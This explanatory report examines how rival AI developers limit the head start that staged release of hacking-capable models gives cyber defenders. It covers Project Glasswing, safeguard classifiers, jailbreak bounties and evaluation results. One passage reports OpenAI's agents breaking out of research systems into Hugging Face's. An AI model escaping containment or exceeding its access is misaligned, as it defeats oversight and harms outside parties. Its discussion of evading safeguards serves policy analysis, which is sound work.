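# How rival closed AI models limit one developer's head start for cyber defenders

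## Staged release and how a rival can end the head start

Staged release means giving a new AI model to selected users before the public. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI did this with models that are unusually good at finding software weaknesses and using them to break in. Maintainers of important software get the model early and use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own code, while attackers have to wait. The defenders' head start is the time during which they have a hacking ability that attackers cannot yet get.

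A developer that gives defenders a head start does not control how long it lasts. Several companies train models of similar strength, and any of them can offer the public an equally capable model. Most of these models are closed, meaning that users can reach them only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor users, refuse requests and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

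### Why the order of access matters

All large programs contain mistakes, and some of these let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it. A defender has to find such a flaw, confirm that it is real and write a patch to fix it. An attacker also has to find the flaw, so much of the work is the same, but then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, form guesses and run the program to test them. A successful run produced a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a proof-of-concept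 exploit, which is what a maintainer needs to fix the bug but also gives an attacker a good part of an attack.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability was an unintended result of general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws. The researchers asked two models to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had already patched. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, cite this skill as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release the model generally.

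The developer ran these tests on its own product, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reached a compatible if narrower result. It ran Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had a way in. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended system.

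If both sides get such a model on the same day, attackers have less to do. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the patch and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it. The patch also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build exploits from only the public identifier of a known flaw and the code change that fixed it, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. In another Anthropic test, reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Giving defenders the model first therefore offers some protection, because attackers without it are slower to find unknown flaws and to turn published patches into exploits.

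Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, citing the history of fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but fuzzing is now a routine part of securing open-source code. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds crashes and leaves the exploit to a human expert, whereas Anthropic engineers with no security training got complete exploits from Mythos Preview overnight. Carlini and colleagues also say that attackers could gain in the short term if developers release such models carelessly, and staged release is meant to address that short-term risk.

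### Project Glasswing and its precedent

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the programme through which the company gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It chose this small group of organisations for its reach. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, the fix protects everyone who runs their software and installs the update.

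On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying for access. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 had them.

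In the same June announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would need far more robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged that it had built them and released Claude Fable 5 to the public, 63 days after the launch of Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two names refer to one underlying model. The public gets it with safeguards as Fable 5, while the Glasswing partners get it as Mythos 5, with the safeguards on hacking lifted. This arrangement has lasted, apart from an interruption from 12 June to 1 July that followed a US government directive. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a wider trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users hacking abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

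OpenAI had tried staged release seven years earlier with GPT-2, a model that wrote text. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to produce fake news, impersonations and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. By June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had already rebuilt the full model, using computing time donated by Google and 600 to 800 euros of his own money (*Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, 2019). He planned to publish it on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published their own copy in August, at a cost of about $50,000 in cloud computing, according to Gokaslan,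 Cohen and colleagues in *OpenGPT-2* (2019). By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues conceded in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that motivated actors could reproduce the results whether or not OpenAI released the model. No student could train a rival to Mythos Preview for $50,000, so far fewer groups could replicate it. OpenAI also found no strong evidence of misuse in those nine months, so the episode is better evidence of how fast a lead can disappear than of the harm that follows.

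### How long the head start lasts

The phrase "head start" appears on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* product page, without a definition. A simple one is enough to work with. Let s be the date on which defenders get access to the new ability. Rival i matches that ability on date mᵢ and holds it back from the public for a further time dᵢ, so attackers can get it from that rival on date mᵢ + dᵢ. The head start runs until the earliest such date among all the rivals:

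head start = minᵢ (mᵢ + dᵢ) − s

Take three invented rivals, with the months counted from s.

| Rival | Matches the ability after | Holds it back for | Attackers can get it after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 6 months | 7 months |
| B | 4 months | 0 months | 4 months |
| C | 9 months | 0 months | 9 months |

The head start lasts four months and ends when B releases its model. A is by far the fastest rival, but its caution keeps attackers from using its model until month 7, well after B's release.

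How much one rival's delay extends the head start depends on when the others release. If A holds back for a year instead of six months, the head start is still four months. If B holds back for two months, the head start grows to six months. If B holds back for a year, the head start grows only to seven months, because A then releases first, and further waiting by B doesn't help unless A waits longer too.

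Nobody knows rivals' release dates in advance, so each additional rival shortens the expected head start. If each rival is equally likely to release at month 4 or month 8, independently of the others, the head start averages six months with one rival. With two, it lasts eight months only if both release late, which has a one-in-four chance, so the average falls to five months. With four, the average is four and a quarter months. Real rivals buy similar chips and read the same papers, so their release dates tend to move together, which weakens the effect but does not eliminate it.

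Industry-wide forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how long the head start will last. In its June announcement, Anthropic expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after 7 April, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The head start ends with the first such release, which could come well before many companies have these models.

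The terms are also harder to pin down in practice. The starting date varies by partner. Some had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April announcement, while the organisations that joined in June got it about two months after. If a rival had released an equal model on 1 August, the earliest partners would have had at least 16 weeks and the newcomers less than nine. A rival also doesn't match every ability at once, and might equal Mythos Preview at finding flaws some time before it can build exploits as well. The holding-back time has to be the actual one, which may differ from what the developer intended. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

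The first developer can also end the head start by releasing its own model, so the calculation should include it alongside its rivals. Anyone could use Anthropic's Fable 5 from 9 June, day 63. Whether that ended the head start depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that the safeguards leave Fable 5 with none of the unique offensive capabilities of Mythos 5. If that is right, attackers gained little that day and the partners kept their lead. The formula should use the date on which attackers can use the ability, which may be later than the date on which the model goes on sale.

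### Three ways a rival can offer the ability

The gap between those two dates depends on how a rival releases its model. It can offer an equally capable model as a guarded closed service, a weakly guarded closed service, or downloadable weights.

Fable 5 is an example of a guarded closed service. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who narrowly evades them will usually get something of little use in an attack. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests. An attacker would need a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. The most valuable kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range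 of requests. Anthropic reports that outside researchers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing under a bug bounty, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which only vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted access, according to Axios.

To a paying customer, a weakly guarded closed service can look the same as a well-guarded one, but its safeguards take less work to get round. The developer may have trained the model to refuse only the crudest requests, or built classifiers that a single universal jailbreak defeats. An attacker who knows the technique then has nearly everything that a vetted defender has. Every request still passes through the developer's own machines, so the developer can ban accounts, withdraw the model or repair the safeguards. When researchers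 at Amazon found a way past part of Fable 5's protection, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Such a repair can block later attempts, but attackers keep any exploits they obtained before it.

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up all of these controls. People can run the model on their own computers, where no one logs what they ask, and train it further to remove its refusals. People were already retraining released models in 2019, when, as OpenAI reported, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist positions to show that it could generate propaganda for four different ideologies. The developer can later take down its own copy of the weights, but it can't delete the copies other people have made. Once a rival publishes weights for a model that matches the ability of the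 first developer's model, the head start is over, at least against attackers who can afford the hardware to run it.

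## Four views on whether one developer's restraint achieves anything

A developer that holds a model back gives up revenue so that defenders get a head start, which a rival can end at any time. Some people think this is worth doing even if the head start lasts only a few months. Others think one company's caution barely slows attackers. A third view is that defenders would be safer if far more of them had the best models, and a fourth is that staged release works only when all the leading developers take part. These views overlap, and some writers hold more than one.

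### A short head start is worth having

Anthropic's announcements contain the fullest version of this argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Other developers will soon have models as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, whatever Anthropic does.
2. A fairly small number of organisations maintain the software that everyone else depends on. With a few months' access, they can fix the most dangerous flaws before attackers find them.
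3. The same months give institutions time to change how they handle flaws, and give other developers an example to copy.
4. So it is worth holding the model back for a few months, even though the ability will spread in the end.

The first premise rests on the June forecast, in which Anthropic predicted that many of its rivals would reach the level of Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Anthropic said the rivals might then release the ability unguarded, but gave no date for that. The forecast therefore covers the matching date mᵢ in the head-start formula, but not the holding-back time dᵢ. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* went further and predicted what attackers would be able to get. It expected the capabilities to be "widely accessible" within months, making attacks cheaper and faster.

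Twenty days before Anthropic's June forecast, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that one rival had already caught up. He and Anthropic could both be right, because OpenAI was only one company and Anthropic may have used "Mythos-class" to mean a model that could build exploits as well as find flaws.

Anthropic could support the second premise by pointing to the organisations it had chosen. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners who joined in June could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also have to know which flaws are dangerous, and the model seems to help with that. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could chain minor bugs into a serious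 exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix.

Anthropic also wanted Glasswing to change habits, and planned to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed. Some outsiders accepted the need for a pause. On the day of the launch, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) endorsed the restriction in the title of *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

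In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues more generally for making good use of a short delay. The cost of training the very best model keeps rising, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Keeping a fixed level of hacking ability away from attackers therefore gets harder every year. Toner would rather make the most of what she calls an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

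An adaptation buffer can be longer than a head start. The head start begins when defenders get the model, while the buffer begins as soon as people can clearly foresee the ability, so better forecasting lengthens the buffer, as does a later release. Defenders can also use the buffer for work that doesn't require the model. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She admits that AI may advance so quickly that the buffer is too short for any of this.

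It is hard to tell whether other developers have copied Anthropic. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for vetted users, but through an existing programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The Chinese developer Z.ai looks more like an imitator. In August it gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and delayed publishing the weights, though only by two weeks.

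### Rivals catch up anyway, and most defenders go without

Schneier's brief note of 13 May contains the core of the opposite case. AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 generally available. If a rival sells the same ability to anyone, Anthropic keeps nothing from attackers by withholding its own model.

A month later Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, added a reason why rivals catch up so fast. Much of what a model can do depends on its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools, controls how it is used and sometimes combines it with other models. Programmers can write a better harness without a data centre, and once Mythos had shown what was possible, open-source programmers began building harnesses to bring weaker models up to a similar level. Schneier judged that they largely succeeded. He thought people should assume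 that other leading models were no more than a few months behind and open ones less than a year. He was criticising the US government's order against Fable 5 and concluded that a ban could only briefly delay the problem, but his reasoning applies equally to a developer's voluntary restraint.

The case against the restriction also rests on the harm to defenders left out of it. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that Anthropic had handed Mythos to "a few dozen very wealthy organizations". A company outside the programme has to protect itself with weaker tools and wait for the partners' patches. If attackers can soon get an equal model elsewhere while honest defenders outside the group go without, the restriction mostly benefits the chosen group and the developer's reputation. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called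 the launch "very much a PR play".

These two complaints weaken each other. If GPT-5.5 is as good as Mythos, a defender without Mythos can use GPT-5.5 and has lost little. If Mythos is much better, the excluded defenders have a real grievance, but the partners also have a real head start. A sceptic could reply that skilled attackers can get the most out of a public model with a good harness and a jailbreak, while a hospital's small IT department can't. That is plausible, but it is a narrower claim than that the restriction achieves nothing.

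Much therefore depends on whether Mythos was ahead in the first place. The best-known evidence against a lead comes from AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Its researchers showed eight cheaper models the relevant code for two flaws that Anthropic had publicised, in the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. All eight identified the FreeBSD flaw, and one fully identified the OpenBSD flaw. Schneier cited this work in April. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, made a similar argument when he dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama".

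*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why the AISLE result proves less than people thought. AISLE told the models which code to read and hinted at what might be wrong with it, whereas Anthropic had pointed Mythos at a whole program. When Semgrep, another security company, gave several models the right files without the hints, none of them found either flaw. AISLE also asked its models only to reason about exploits, not to build them. According to the essay, Schneier appears to be an adviser to AISLE.

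Daniel Stenberg had more direct evidence, from a Mythos scan of curl, the very widely used data-transfer program he maintains. The scan found one low-severity flaw, and Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already checked curl's code, though, which left less for Mythos to find. Mythos found far more flaws in Firefox, a larger and more complicated program. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, and Mythos had found 271 of them.

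Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits, but that its lead in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing also brought a surge in spending on the search. Some reports that the two models were level came from tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The sceptics therefore have a decent case about finding flaws but a poor one about building exploits, which worried Anthropic most. Cheng and colleagues were especially concerned that the model could join the pieces of an exploit into a complete attack. Schneier himself wrote in April that finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier for an AI than finding and exploiting it, so defenders have an advantage for now, though it will probably shrink as stronger models reach the public.

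### Wide access is the better defence

OpenAI and Z.ai both want many more defenders to have strong models. OpenAI wants to check who they are first, while Z.ai wants to let everyone download the weights.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI expects many developers to soon offer hacking-capable models, some with open weights. According to its *Cybersecurity action plan*, a capable mid-range model already gives attackers a meaningful advantage. If so, keeping the best models from most defenders hurts defenders more than attackers. And since the world's systems depend on everyone from large companies to volunteer maintainers, a short list of partners will miss most of the people who need help. OpenAI concludes that it should equip as many defenders as it can verify. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI rejects restricting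 such models to a limited group of approved partners. In April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

How much access these people get depends on their tier. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scheme in which most approved defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which gives them the company's general models with fewer blocks on security work. Daybreak Red gives them models trained specially for security research. Users of either tier must prove their identity, accept monitoring and attest that their work is authorised. OpenAI tested how often its models would comply with requests for exploit chains, ways round a login and other advanced techniques. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of these requests, and the general model in Daybreak Blue completed 2%. OpenAI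 therefore offers broad access for finding and repairing flaws but much narrower access for the exploit-writing that made Anthropic hold back. In June Anthropic said that it also intended to widen access, by expanding a verification programme to give many more organisations Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks.

Identity checks protect defenders only while attackers can't get similar capabilities elsewhere. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to admitting this in *The Defender's Window* on 17 August. OpenAI's own agents had recently broken out of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Brockman saw the incident as a preview of what a typical attacker would soon be able to do. He wrote that OpenAI had started releasing its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders that year, and that various companies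 had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He added that the next of these, due at the end of August, seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman didn't name the model, but The Next Web noted in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* that his link led to GLM-5.3.

Brockman told companies to start scanning their own systems immediately, with OpenAI's tools or a competitor's, and to fix what they found. He did not call for a ban on open weights. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends and competes with the developers he warns about, so he is not neutral. But Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 465*, an issue of his newsletter, that AISI had also found the gap between open and closed models narrowing.

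Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, presents downloadable weights as a defence. In a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield". It seems to reason that open software exposes its flaws to everyone, so everyone should have the means to find them first. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code with a GLM model if their maintainers asked. Wagner, of the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that this looked like a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics", one that treats openness as an asset.

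Two events in the summer of 2026 helped Z.ai's case. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut the model off for everyone because it could not tell foreigners from Americans. The same week, Z.ai released an earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2. Invezz's *China's GLM-5.2 explained* (2026) reports that Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said the path to artificial general intelligence "must never be enclosed by high walls". Later, after a break-in at Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on the leading American models had blocked its requests for help. To avoid this problem, Brockman recommends that security teams apply for trusted access before they have an emergency, but a team that has already downloaded a model doesn't need anyone's approval.

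Attackers can use open-weight models too. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public it could not control how people changed or used them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai, which restricted GLM-5.3 for a couple of weeks, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which make users register for as long as they offer their most capable hacking models. Z.ai says that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. This shows that a defender can use the models well, but not that defenders generally act on what they find before attackers do, which they must if open weights are to protect people.

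### Staged release has to be a common practice or a rule

The least patient developer decides when the head start ends, and competition gives every developer a reason to be impatient. So one company's staging will not last unless all the leading developers adopt the same practice or governments enforce a rule. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, drew much the same conclusion from the April announcement in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He gave Anthropic credit for its restraint but thought that OpenAI or xAI might well show none. Without government oversight of releases, he wrote, "we are entirely at the mercy of individual CEOs".

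Before Mythos, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which AI systems people build, and how those systems spread, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They wanted society to put more effort into adapting. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) makes a similar argument about hacking, that controlled access may gain time but is unlikely to last when technology spreads so quickly around the world. The report is more hopeful about the longer term, when AI might favour defenders if investment and coordination continue.

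Clark summarises a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, for how developers could coordinate. A US standards body, modelled on the self-regulator of the American securities industry, would test the most capable models. Developers would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release, and review could become mandatory once the tests had proved effective. The testers would have the model during those 30 days, but the maintainers of vulnerable software might not, so the review alone would not guarantee defenders a head start. It would, however, give participating developers a common delay, and the body could add early access for defenders.

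The writers who deal most specifically with hacking use the term differential access, which means shaping who can use hacking-capable models so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer might encourage every defender to use a weak model, give a stronger one only to vetted users, and keep the strongest for a handful of organisations. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a programme of this kind. In *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a later memo for the same think tank, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that the US government should take the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI can't do enough by themselves.

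Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue that developers don't see the classified intelligence that would show which systems are most at risk. Glasswing also doesn't cover software that the government wrote for its own use, which only the government can repair. Hospitals and utilities run all day and often can't stop to install a patch, they say, so finding more flaws may give attackers more to exploit. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so many defenders can't afford to scan constantly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to negotiate agreements with the leading developers that keep current and future models available to agencies and infrastructure operators.

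Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call the companies' programmes important steps and do not claim that one developer's staging is useless. Their proposals would put more defenders to work during the head start but would not make any rival wait.

A rule strict enough to make every rival wait could itself do harm. Toner's essay replies to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. Rules against the spread of a fixed AI ability would likewise put more and more people under suspicion as the necessary hardware got cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary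 government intervention?* argues that nuclear non-proliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium. Toner objects to indefinite restrictions, but she favours keeping new models private at first and publishing open equivalents months or years later.

### Where the views part

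People on different sides often cite similar estimates of how close rivals are. Schneier puts other leading models a few months behind, Anthropic puts many companies 6 to 12 months behind, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Anthropic treats a gap of this size as time defenders can use, while Schneier treats it as a sign that holding back is futile. The estimates would resolve more of this disagreement if they covered finding flaws and building exploits separately.

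People also disagree about what counts as making an ability available. Schneier counted GPT-5.5's abilities as available because anyone could buy access to it. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, and its safeguards, if they hold, keep attackers from using much of what it can do. Anthropic can't easily agree with Schneier, because it released Fable 5 on the theory that a public model with safeguards preserves the defenders' lead. If that is right, a rival's model with equally good safeguards must preserve it too.

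Open weights are a harder problem, one that mostly concerns Chinese developers. Clark observes that most AI policy ideas assume a small number of companies that can screen users and block requests on their own platforms. If Z.ai and others keep publishing weights a few months behind the best closed models, Anthropic's short list and OpenAI's identity checks will restrict access only until similar open models appear, and neither company controls when that happens. If Chinese developers start to hold back for longer than two weeks, one American company's restraint will achieve more.

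How much a delay helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that trusted access helps when defenders also set priorities quickly and have an effective process for fixing flaws. If defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them. Anthropic likewise regards checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. An extra month helps an organisation that installs patches within days far more than one that installs them once a year.

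Finally, the writers differ over whether coordination is feasible. Schneier believes the problem needs action by the whole species but no mechanism for it exists, so he agrees with the advocates of common rules about what would work but does not expect it to happen. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue explore the more modest goal of coordinating between their two countries against misuse of AI by groups that answer to neither government. Toner thinks less depends on whether coordination is feasible, because local governments, companies and individuals can do much of the work of strengthening defences without an international agreement.

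## How close American closed models are in hacking ability

A rival cannot end the head start until it has a model that matches the first developer's. In April 2026 the UK's AISI found GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview at hacking. In July its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published test results in which GPT-5.5 scored slightly above Mythos Preview on one test and far below it on another. The tests measure different skills, so how close the two models are depends on which skill an attacker needs.

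### What the tests measure

Many of the tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI has 96 of them at four levels of difficulty. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the levels by human experience. The easiest tasks need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Apprentice tasks suit someone with one to three years in the field, practitioner tasks someone with three to ten, and expert tasks someone with more than ten. The skills tested include web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). AISI calls these tasks narrow because each one tests a skill on its own.

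A real attack combines many skills, so AISI also uses cyber ranges. The one it cites most, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. An attempt ends when the model has used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. The range has no active defenders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that it also lacks defensive tools and contains a path to the target that the designers built in.

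CAISI's own capture-the-flag test, CTF-Archive, uses 285 difficult challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. CAISI also uses ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, so ExploitBench tests whether it can build an exploit, not whether it can find the flaw. Most capture-the-flag tasks don't separate the two skills. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, and it earns up to 16 points per flaw. It earns the fewest points for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, more for reading and writing memory that should be out of reach, and the most for arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

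For its capability tests, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are the classifiers and other filters a developer places around a model. Anthropic and OpenAI do the same in their own tests. CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place. The scores measure what a model can do for someone with privileged access, which may be much more than the public can get from it.

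### Level in April, on most measures

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete the range. Willison (2026) linked to AISI's findings on 30 April in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*.

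The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The margins of error were 8.0 and 8.7 points, much larger than the gap. Both models scored far higher than their makers' other models, with GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten attempts, and each model averaged around 22 steps.

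The gap on the expert tasks is probably only a few successful attempts. All four percentages fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts per task, the same number of attempts AISI gave Mythos Preview earlier in the month. If that is right, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 attempts and Mythos Preview in 72. AISI's first report put Mythos Preview at 73%, so AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

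In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, against three of ten for GPT-5.5. That looks like a clear lead, but ten attempts are too few to establish one. Nine of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the models were equally good, the chance that exactly k of those nine successes would belong to Mythos Preview is

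P(k) = C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding up the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives 0.185. Doubling that, to allow for an equally uneven split in favour of GPT-5.5, gives 0.37. This is Fisher's exact test, and it means that two equally good models would produce a split of six to three or worse more than a third of the time.

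The test doesn't show that the models are equal either. If one model succeeds in three of ten attempts, a rival would need nine successes in ten to pass the usual 5% threshold, because eight gives a probability of 0.07. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would need about 40 to 50 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

A harder range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it in April. The newer version of Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts, whereas GPT-5.5 had failed. The difference could also be due to chance, but it favours the same model. The newer version's success also shows that a developer can improve a model's hacking ability without giving it a new name, which makes it hard to say when a rival has caught up.

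### Exploits show a larger gap

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares a Chinese model with American ones, gives July scores for the same two models. Claude Opus 4.8 is the weaker Anthropic model that answers requests blocked in Fable 5. Figures after ± are standard errors.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (% of challenges completed) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
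| ExploitBench (% of available points) | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |

GPT-5.5 is close to Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks but close to Opus 4.8 at building exploits. On CTF-Archive, it leads Opus 4.8 by 22 points and Mythos Preview by 4.9 points, though the lead over Mythos Preview could easily be chance because the standard error of that difference is about 3.9 points. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scores barely higher than Opus 4.8 and trails Mythos Preview by 16.5 points, more than ten times the standard error of 1.6.

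Easy tests can also hide a gap, which the method behind CAISI's overall rankings helps to explain. CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

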